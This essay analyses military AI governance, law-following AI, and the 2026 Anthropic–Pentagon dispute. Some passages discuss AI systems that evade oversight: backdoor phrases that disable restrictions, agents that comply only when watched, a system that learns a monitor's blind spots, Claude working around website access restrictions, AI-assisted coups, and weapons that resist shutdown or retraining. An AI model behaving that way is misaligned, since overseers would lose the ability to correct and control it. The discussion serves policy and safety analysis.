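Supporters of a treaty can also dispute Ruhl's view of its chances. Maas and colleagues point out that states and campaigners have restrained other weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons, often more successfully than people first expected. Ninety-six states attended the General Assembly's first consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots. Garcia reports that the Assembly's first resolution on the subject won 164 votes in 2023.

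On the other side, campaigners have lost an advantage they had in 2020. That year, Aguirre called autonomous weapons the easiest available test of cooperation between military powers, because the public disliked them and few companies made money from them. The critic correctly predicted in reply that this would change as the weapons became more useful in battle.

A treaty without the major military powers could still protect civilians from the armies of the countries that joined, but it would do little about escalation between the powers that stayed out. So Ruhl's advice to concentrate on those powers makes sense for a donor who cares mainly about nuclear war, but much less for one who cares mainly about civilians in smaller wars.

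## Research and rules that serve both concerns, and where they conflict

A donor or ministry has to choose between the two concerns only when the same work can't serve both. Since 2018, several scholars have argued that a lot of work can serve both. Most of them had civilian AI in mind, and some of their proposals apply to weapons better than others.

### Proposals for cooperation

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum used the name "presentists" for people who want attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists" for those who want it to go to the radical changes that later AI could bring. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Baum thought the two groups disagreed quite fundamentally about what to work on. He proposed dividing people instead into those who develop AI out of intellectual interest and those who do it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who want to benefit society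 could then work together on professional norms, technical research and policy for all AI. This settles little about weapons, because a Ukrainian engineer who builds self-guiding drones and a campaigner who wants to ban them are both trying to benefit society.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Their near-term examples were privacy and algorithmic bias, but the claim is at least as true of military AI, where the same flawed detection model can lead to civilian deaths when used for targeting and to a false alarm when used for early warning. Connected problems may still need different remedies. Better training images would help with both uses, while requiring a lawyer to approve each strike would help only with targeting.

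Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the camps could agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them, just as two legislators can both vote for compulsory seat belts when one wants to save lives and the other wants to save hospitals money. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, name audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as areas where such an agreement might work, though they think the chance of one is perhaps slim. The camps have partly reached one on weapons, since Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute both campaigned for a treaty.

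The two camps' reasons for wanting a rule matter again when negotiators draft it. Humanitarian lawyers worry least about weapons that attack only other unmanned weapons, since nobody is on board, and negotiators could win votes by exempting these weapons. But they are the weapons Aguirre most fears will cause an accidental war. A treaty with that exemption might fully satisfy the humanitarian lawyers while omitting what people concerned about long-term AI risks most wanted.

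Sætra and Danaher propose that both camps adopt the methods companies use to manage risk. An organization lists its risks, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and allocates its effort accordingly. It can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Their example is a chemical company that deals with spills today while it prepares for the end of its carbon-intensive business. A defence ministry could use such a list to spot when it has ten people working on one risk and nobody on another.

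The method has two weaknesses when applied to war. First, an army that replaces its soldiers with unreliable drones transfers risk to foreign civilians, yet the army's own list may show this as an improvement. Sætra and Danaher remark that transferring a risk is a good option for corporations but not for society, and the same holds for armies. Second, the law forbids some acts regardless of how they score. For example, a commander may not tolerate a deliberate attack on a clinic, even if few deaths are expected.

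A law review article summarized in Lawfare calls the two kinds of risk "mostly complementary", because whichever kind regulators fear, they need to oversee AI at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning. The need for checks after fine-tuning applies well to military AI. A contractor can retrain a civilian model on target data after it has passed its safety tests, and only a later check would reveal the change. But a civilian regulator can't make that check if the law exempts military systems, as the EU's AI Act does.

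### What a targeting system can teach about advanced AI

People who think the two concerns complement each other often point to shared technical problems. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre says that early versions of both autonomous weapons and AGI are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent. This limits how much we can learn about the later versions from research on the early ones.

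Researchers studying behaviour in unfamiliar conditions might, for example, train a targeting model to detect images unlike anything in its training data and pass them to an analyst. Weapon reviewers and early-warning staff could both use that result immediately, and the method might also work for image recognition inside larger systems. A far more capable system would probably fail differently. It might fully understand a new situation and find a route to its goal that nobody had foreseen, as Claude did when it worked around access restrictions on real websites. A detector for unusual images would miss this kind of failure, because it can happen with ordinary input.

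Armies have a problem that civilian developers don't, because they want weapons that their own officers can predict but their enemies can't. Aguirre expects simple rules, which make a weapon predictable, to compete with improvisation, which makes it effective against other machines. People who fear loss of control want the simple rules, so some military research will work against their aims.

Testing before use is most informative for systems that cannot tell a test from real use. A classifier that spares 3,000 civilians on a test range will give the same answers to the same images in combat, but a capable agent might not. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask how anyone can know that an agent will obey the law as faithfully when left alone as when watched, and how to rule out a "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that switches off its restrictions. If the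 phrase has five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about three million years. Classifier tests provide no evidence about either problem, but agents can be tested by the same kind of institution, one whose evaluators are independent of the manufacturer, keep records of failures, and can stop a purchase.

Research on whether an AI system's explanations are true would help with both concerns. Even a crude explanation can be useful to an analyst. If software shows which images and phone records raised a building's score, the analyst may notice that the images are ten years old. Such software has no goals that would lead it to mislead the analyst. But a language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a model with goals of its own could write whatever wins approval.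 Research that only makes explanations more convincing could therefore worsen automation bias today and hide misalignment later. One way to test an explanation is to remove the evidence that the system cites and see whether its answer changes.

A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, so a person can control it only in advance, by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. These limits work because the gun is bolted to the ship, so we learn little from them about controlling software that can copy itself to another computer. The alternative is to have one AI monitor another. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the more promising ideas in AI safety, because people without such help will not be able to judge what very capable systems are doing. An army could try it now by having a monitor check the targets another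 AI proposes. If that AI makes 200 bad proposals by mistake and the monitor catches 95% of them, ten get through. But a system that knew what the monitor tends to miss could make only bad proposals of that kind, and most of the 200 might get through.

Researchers in each field also need access to the other's findings, but Aguirre expects secrecy in both. A military laboratory that learns how to fool its own targeting model has a strong reason not to publish, because an enemy could use the method against it.

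### A weapons treaty as practice for governing advanced AI

Aguirre's post calls the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for the governance of AGI. Written out as premises, the reasoning is:

1. Governing AGI will require rival states to cooperate, with their armed forces on board.
2. The institutions and habits this takes will not appear quickly or from nowhere.
3. Autonomous weapons raise similar problems, including arms races, secrecy, unclear responsibility, and systems that people can't predict or control.
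4. States can reach an agreement on at least some of these weapons.
5. The experience and the precedent will carry over to AGI.

The second premise is the best supported. Aguirre noted in 2020 that bodies such as the OECD leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they never practise reaching agreement on the hardest issues. The newer civilian forums also leave out military questions.

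Readers disputed the first premise in the comments. One saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. Aguirre conceded that the weapons work would set less of a precedent if private companies developed AGI slowly and governments mattered little. Since then, the American and Chinese presidents have discussed advanced AI in person, so governments evidently don't intend to leave it to companies.

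The third premise does not account for a difference in rivals' incentives. Rivals have a selfish reason to agree on preventing loss of control, as they do on nuclear command, but not on preventing careless targeting. Agreements on targeting, meant as practice, might therefore be harder to reach than the later agreements on loss of control.

The critic whose doubts about drone swarms appear above also questioned the fifth premise, asking what the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines had taught anyone about AGI. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the better comparison. That convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Its record is still a useful lesson for governing AI, because someone can hide a forbidden project in a data centre at least as well as in a laboratory.

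The critic also thought a ban would waste an opportunity to practise building dangerous systems responsibly, which humanity needs to do if it is going to build AGI. Under a ban, the critic argued, people would learn only how to forbid such systems. Aguirre answered that nobody expects a ban on every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones.

Other readers thought the line between autonomous and other weapons too vague to enforce. One of them correctly predicted the trouble with decision-support systems, writing that a rule requiring a human in the loop may change nothing if that human sits in an office and presses "confirm" every time. Aguirre did not claim to have solved the problem, but said that experts who met to look for workable rules had come up with many good ideas. The CCW group's 2026 characterization draws the line more clearly, but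 still doesn't address the human who only presses "confirm".

The same readers feared that campaigners would use up governments' goodwill on a lesser issue, and that a badly drafted weapons rule would lose campaigners the trust they need later for a rule on AGI. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill is finite and expected each agreement to make the next one easier, but agreed that a treaty on powerful AI would matter more if it came to a choice. There is little evidence either way. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same autumn that the Geneva talks were failing, so they were still willing to talk despite the quarrel over weapons.

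Repeated failure to agree on AI weapons should make people less hopeful about an agreement on AGI, but how much less depends on why the talks failed. Suppose that in 2020 someone saw a 50% chance that the great powers were capable of a binding agreement on dangerous AI. They also thought that capable powers would have a 60% chance of concluding a weapons treaty by now, and incapable ones 5%. Since there is no treaty, they should lower the 50% to about 30%. If they had given even capable powers only a 20% chance, because the weapons are so useful in battle, they should lower it only to about 46%.

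Negotiators who want rules on advanced AI can also learn from the failure. They could avoid a forum where any one state can block a mandate, and start with a danger that each rival fears for itself. They can learn this without a treaty, although the precedent that Aguirre hoped for requires one.

### Law-following AI and the danger of coups

Another proposal, from O'Keefe and colleagues, is for governments to use only AI agents that refuse illegal actions, even when their superiors order them. The paper calls this law-following AI and defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Its opposite is the "AI henchman", which serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever doing so is advantageous and unlikely to be discovered.

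In 2020 the legal scholar Ashley Deeks assumed that programmers would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict into an autonomous weapon. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date, because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In their view, the agents should obey the core of constitutional and criminal law but need not obey every minor rule.

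In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI agents, which specializes in cyber operations, to assassinate the rival candidate. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, because the order is murder and also violates the laws of war, since the candidate is a civilian. They would also have a strong personal reason to refuse, because a court could send them to prison, a threat that would not deter AI agents.

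*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to help. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that replacing these people with loyal machines removes that safeguard. Military AI that refuses illegal orders would partly restore it and would also protect civilians in ordinary wars.

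Refusing to help with a coup might also reduce the risk of losing control to AI. A commenter on the study of coups argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with the job and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself.

The proposal has gaps in the areas that matter most for humanitarian law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make their strongest claim only for a government's coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, law enforcement and prisons, and do not list air strikes abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that an agent facing an unclear rule could predict how a court would decide, but they admit that many rules binding the executive never reach a court. Judges very rarely rule on whether a particular air strike was proportionate, so an agent would have little to base its prediction on.

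*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing laws, written for humans, may not suit systems that act at superhuman speed or scale. It also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Most war crimes, for example, require that somebody meant to do wrong or knew what would happen.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* raises a more serious, engineering objection. It accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last. An agent might comply during evaluation and stop once oversight weakens. Aligning an agent to the law therefore doesn't avoid the alignment problem, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. They think alignment researchers should prioritize the law partly because elected legislatures produced it, which gives it more legitimacy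 than a company's own list of values. That reason doesn't apply in a dictatorship, where an agent that follows domestic law protects the dictator.

The field is still young. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and is not intended to report a consensus.

### When a system classifies an order as unlawful

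Suppose a colonel orders an armed drone to destroy a radio mast on the roof of an apartment block. The drone's software estimates that the attack would kill thirty civilians and classifies it as disproportionate. The colonel says the mast is being used to direct artillery at a crowded field hospital. That information is not in the software's data, and it may be false.

Aguirre's post describes a dilemma over whether AI weapons should be able to disobey orders. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to commit atrocities, and a weapon that can't disobey removes that barrier. But a weapon that can disobey might become one that nobody can correct. Allowing refusal therefore seems to serve humanitarian law at the expense of human control, though engineers have options besides allowing refusal and requiring total obedience.

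| What the system does | If the order is unlawful | If the system has misjudged a lawful order | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The attack happens | The attack happens | No one is left to refuse |
| Warns, keeps a record, then obeys | The attack happens, with evidence for a trial | The attack happens slightly later | Commanders learn to ignore warnings |
| Halts and refers the order to a second person | The attack happens only if that person agrees | The attack is late | The second person is rushed, or loyal to the first |
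| Refuses, with no appeal | No attack | No attack | The system's mistakes are final |
| Acts against the commander, for instance by disabling other weapons | No attack | The system disarms a force that is acting lawfully | People may lose control entirely |

The bottom two rows are very different. A drone that refuses to attack and hovers or flies home is still under control in the sense that matters most to people who fear advanced AI, because its operators can switch it off, even though they can no longer make it attack. A system that disables other weapons on its own legal judgement is taking control from people, and few on either side of the debate should want it.

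Mistaken refusals would be common even if the software were quite good. Suppose an army gives 10,000 attack orders, of which 100 are unlawful. The software correctly objects to 90 of these, but it also objects to 198 (2%) of the lawful orders, so 69% of its 288 objections are mistakes. If refusals were final, the software would block 198 lawful attacks, including some that would have saved civilians or the army's own troops, and commanders would soon demand a way to turn it off.

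Halting and referring the order to a second person looks like the best of the five for most attacks. At ten minutes each, the 288 cases would take 48 hours of work, which an army could easily spare. Ten unlawful orders would still get through, as would any that the second person approves out of haste or deference. A reviewer who knows that two objections in three are false alarms will be tempted to approve every order referred to them.

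Much depends on who the second person is. For the colonel's order, a military lawyer outside the colonel's chain of command would do. Against a president planning a coup, anyone the president can dismiss is a weak safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues address a related risk that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. An army can't convene a panel during a firefight, but it could use one for orders to deploy weapons inside its own country, which is where coups happen and where a short delay rarely matters.

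Delay is sometimes the greater danger. When a missile is approaching a ship, the ship's defences should not wait for legal review. In such cases, it makes sense to settle the legal questions beforehand, by restricting the system to targets such as incoming missiles, and then let it obey orders.

Two further rules would remove much of the conflict. The first is that an attack needs approval from both the human and the machine, and either can stop it. Humanitarian law already requires people to suspend an attack when they find that it would be unlawful, so this rule extends that duty to the software. The second is that the system never resists an order to stop or shut down, whatever its legal assessment. This rule can also lead to deaths, for example when operators switch off the missile defences. But people who fear advanced AI most want to avoid a machine that decides when its operators may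 switch it off.

The two aims still conflict over retraining. If the system must accept every change to its programming, a commander whose order it refuses can have engineers retrain it to obey. But if it resists changes, nobody can correct it when its legal judgement is wrong. People, rather than the system, therefore have to protect the legal restrictions. A military could let only an office outside the chain of command alter them, require two officials to approve each change, and keep a record that the legislature can inspect. A determined government could still corrupt that office, but it would need more people to cooperate.

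Control over the official interpretation of the law raises the same problem. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. An agent that accepts them will carry out an illegal order once a compliant lawyer declares it legal, but one that relies on its own interpretation might reach bizarre conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whose interpretation the agent should follow. Halting would help here too, because an agent that is unsure can stop without insisting that it is right.

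### Whether certified compliance speeds deployment

Certifying that a weapon follows the law might encourage armies to buy more of it. This worry applies to all the research in this section, since making a targeting system fail less often in snow also lets an army use it in winter. O'Keefe and colleagues present wider adoption as an advantage. They describe law-following AI as a way for governments to adopt AI agents in the military and other areas with a high potential for abuse, while still protecting life and liberty. They say that perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is the opposite one, that requiring proof of compliance first could slow the government's adoption of AI too much.

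The benefit of certifying a system depends on what an army would do without the certificate. Suppose an uncertified system makes an unlawful attack in 5% of cases, a certified one does so in 1%, and either would carry out 1,000 attacks. The certified system would make 10 unlawful attacks. Without certification, there would be 50 if the army deployed the system anyway and none if it didn't. Certification therefore reduces the expected number of unlawful attacks if the chance of deployment without it is above 20%. In general, that chance must exceed the certified system's rate of unlawful attacks divided by the uncertified system's rate, so a certificate that barely improves a system helps only if the army would almost certainly have deployed the system anyway.

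In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that society has not rejected them. The US military used Maven and Claude in Iran without waiting for a public certificate, so for the United States the chance of deployment without certification is surely far above 20%. It may be much lower for a cautious country that is not at war, or for a police force that would face lawsuits. In those cases the worry about legitimation is stronger, because a certificate could lead to the use of weapons that would otherwise not have been deployed.

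The calculation counts only unlawful attacks. A certificate based on distinction and proportionality does not show how a system would behave in a nuclear crisis or whom it would obey during a coup. If certification leads armies to rely more on AI, it could reduce civilian deaths per attack while raising the risks of nuclear escalation and coups. Certifiers could limit this by approving a system only for stated uses, ending the approval when the software changes, and testing whether the system escalates conflicts or obeys illegal domestic orders. These steps would require more evaluators, who are already scarce in both fields.

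## AI companies' safety commitments and military contracts

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two years later, their companies were working for the Pentagon. These companies are a useful test of the distraction argument. If fear of future AI makes people careless about the laws of war, that carelessness should appear in the terms of the companies' military contracts.

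In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract paperwork that a lawsuit forced the government to release.

### What Anthropic refused

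The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Throughout, Anthropic had prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

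Both prohibitions were only written rules, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and can't alter or switch off a model after delivering it. If an officer had broken the rules, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

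Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. He argued that today's most capable models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger both troops and civilians. But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

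Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

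Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company hostile. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

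The government also had a serious argument. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, denied that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans en masse or develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was about who sets the limits on military use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can't remove its executives. Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would agree. But the Pentagon had accepted the two limits when it first bought Claude, and it could have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic.

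### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again in her final decision of 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and applied a law meant for saboteurs too broadly. According to the court, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin added that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

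The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. It declined to suspend the measure after weighing possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considers authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the ruling rests on a 2018 procurement law that was not at issue in California.

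The two courts' views of the facts are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but it could train the next one to refuse more. Katsas's reasoning could therefore create a problem for law-following AI. A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders has deliberately limited what the model will do for the military. If the model refuses an order as unlawful and the Pentagon considers the order lawful, the refusal may look like sabotage.

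On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) pointed out that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and on that basis predicted that it would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

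The Pentagon may stop using Anthropic's models for classified work before the courts reach a final decision. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was moving this work to other companies' models. Even if Anthropic ultimately won in court, the Pentagon would not be obliged to move the work back.

### What the other companies accepted

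Altman announced OpenAI's agreement late on 27 February, hours after the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that the agreement reflects two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". The second is much weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding limit, which ruled out weapons that find their own targets. OpenAI's principle adds little because a commander who switches on such a weapon is already responsible under existing law.

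OpenAI said that it wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies, and that it had refused to remove key technical safeguards. If those safeguards work, they could be more effective than Anthropic's unenforceable promises. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called them "safety theater". Within days, OpenAI was rewriting the contract to rule out domestic surveillance more clearly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

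The Intercept (2026) reports, based on the released documents, that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The reason for wanting this could be innocent, since commercial models can refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from America's public health agency, which has good reasons to ask about diseases.

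But a low refusal rate is a bad target by itself. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 attack orders were unlawful, so a perfect system would refuse those 100, or 1% of the total. A customer who insisted on a refusal rate of at most 0.5% would be asking the system to carry out at least 50 unlawful attacks. A sensible contract would set one limit for refusing lawful orders and another for obeying unlawful ones.

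Google's position has changed the most. Fortune (2024) reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised never to use the start-up's technology for military purposes. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

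In May 2026, Google and several other companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. DW reported seven companies, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reported eight, including Oracle. The announcement allowed "lawful operational use". According to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, one unnamed company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

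### What the limits leave out

The public quarrel made the differences between these terms look larger than they are for anyone on the receiving end of an air strike.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's two principles | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon selects and attacks targets alone | Forbidden | A human must be responsible | Up to the military's lawyers |
| Software ranks targets for an officer | Not covered | A human must be responsible | Up to the military's lawyers |
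| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Up to the government's lawyers |
| Mass surveillance of people abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Up to the government's lawyers |

The second row describes the most important current use. Maven and Claude helped officers find targets in Iran, and neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited this. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's uses. The limits permit such use even if an officer's approval is hasty.

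The last row matters too, because surveillance supplies the data for targeting. If the American military built its own version of Israel's Lavender, Anthropic's terms would not forbid collecting data on non-Americans for it. Amodei's argument that AI makes harmless pieces of data dangerous applies to them as much as to Americans, and the consequences for them can be far worse.

A clause permitting "any lawful use" has a different weakness, since it lets the customer decide whether its own conduct is lawful. Austria and the ICRC interpret humanitarian law more strictly than the United States does, so they might consider a weapon unlawful that the Pentagon could field under the clause in good faith, and courts would seldom settle the disagreement.

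A company's voluntary limits on military AI can't substitute for law for long. Google deleted its pledge not to develop AI for weapons after less than seven years, and it needed nobody's consent to do so. Although a statute or treaty would take longer to write, it would also take longer to abandon.

### What the safety frameworks measure

Each of the three companies also publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In their 2025 versions, the frameworks covered these dangers:

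- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that can do AI research by itself. It also promised to keep an eye on cyber operations.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might evade human control.

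None of the companies' safety commitments had a threshold for targeting mistakes or civilian harm in war. They required special precautions for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not for one that confused schools with barracks.

AI companies' safety frameworks may leave out targeting errors because they are meant to identify new abilities so dangerous that a company should restrict access to the model. Mistaking a school for a barracks is a lack of ability, and the harm depends on who uses the model and how. Rules about such errors seem to fit better in usage policies and contracts. But then the contract is the only protection, and the Pentagon has insisted that contracts contain no such rules beyond the law.

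OpenAI's framework also covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 157 deaths in Minab are far below that threshold. Yet even a low error rate can reach it if an army strikes often enough, and a framework designed around single disasters will miss deaths that accumulate slowly. For example, if the 13,500 strikes attributed to Maven had wrongly killed one civilian for every six strikes, 2,250 civilians would have died.

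The frameworks fit the distraction argument better than the contracts do. They were written largely by people who fear catastrophe, and they measure what those people fear. But the gap doesn't show that the same staff would otherwise have been testing targeting software, since a company with no interest in catastrophe might have published no framework.

### Khlaaf and West on the meaning of safety

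Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the frameworks do active harm. Both also worked on "Mind the Gap", and Khlaaf is a safety engineer who was once at OpenAI. Their 2025 paper adds a claim about engineering standards, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies decide how much risk they will accept from a dangerous technology, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit.
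2. No society has yet decided this for AI.
3. AI companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own definitions of safety, which concern a model's intentions and general abilities instead of the hazards of a particular use.
4. These definitions borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering, so officials may believe that a system meets standards it has never been tested against.
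5. Talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk then makes it seem acceptable to deploy the system quickly.
6. Armies therefore field AI that they would have rejected under their older standards.

The first step draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West stress that he did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not justify skipping the step.

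Their best example of the third and fourth steps is the "safety case", which to an engineer is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Google DeepMind's framework used the term for something that helps set a safety target, but a real safety case has to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. Other companies promise to show that a model will not undermine their safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying how unlikely these events must be. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed similarly. In computer security it is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to intruders, while AI companies usually use the term for trying to provoke a model into harmful answers.

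Khlaaf and West contrast this vagueness with Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The last column below adds the number of tests in a row a system would have to pass before its testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the upper limit for its level.

| Level | Failures allowed when needed | Tests without a failure |
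|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Military AI does badly on this scale. Claude Opus 4.6, with 92% on WARBENCH, would reach only the lowest level, and GPT-5.4 Pro and Maven, on its old figures, would not reach even that. The comparison is loose, because the scale is meant for devices such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. In targeting, the closest equivalent is the human check, and reviewers who catch half of the wrong names fail 50% of the time.

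Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in stranger and less predictable ways than people do. But the human analysts in the Maven comparison, who scored 84%, would also fall short of the scale's lowest level, so an army that applied the standard strictly could not attack anything. Humanitarian law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the alternatives. A comparison with human performance is therefore relevant to the decision, though not sufficient.

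The sixth step has the least support. The paper shows that the Pentagon chose weak evaluation methods. Its Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate language models for defence, tested their general capabilities before a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it. But the paper does not identify a system that officials approved because a company's definition of safety had misled them. Hegseth's conduct suggests that the department scorns safety and so has little need for a misleading definition of it. He cut the weapons-testing office, and his January memo mocked "Responsible AI".

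Khlaaf and West quote Vice-President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", but by building things such as reliable power plants. Safety engineering produces reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West argue that Vance could treat safety and building as opposites only because AI companies had taught politicians to associate safety with speculation. They may be right, although politicians complained about safety rules long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

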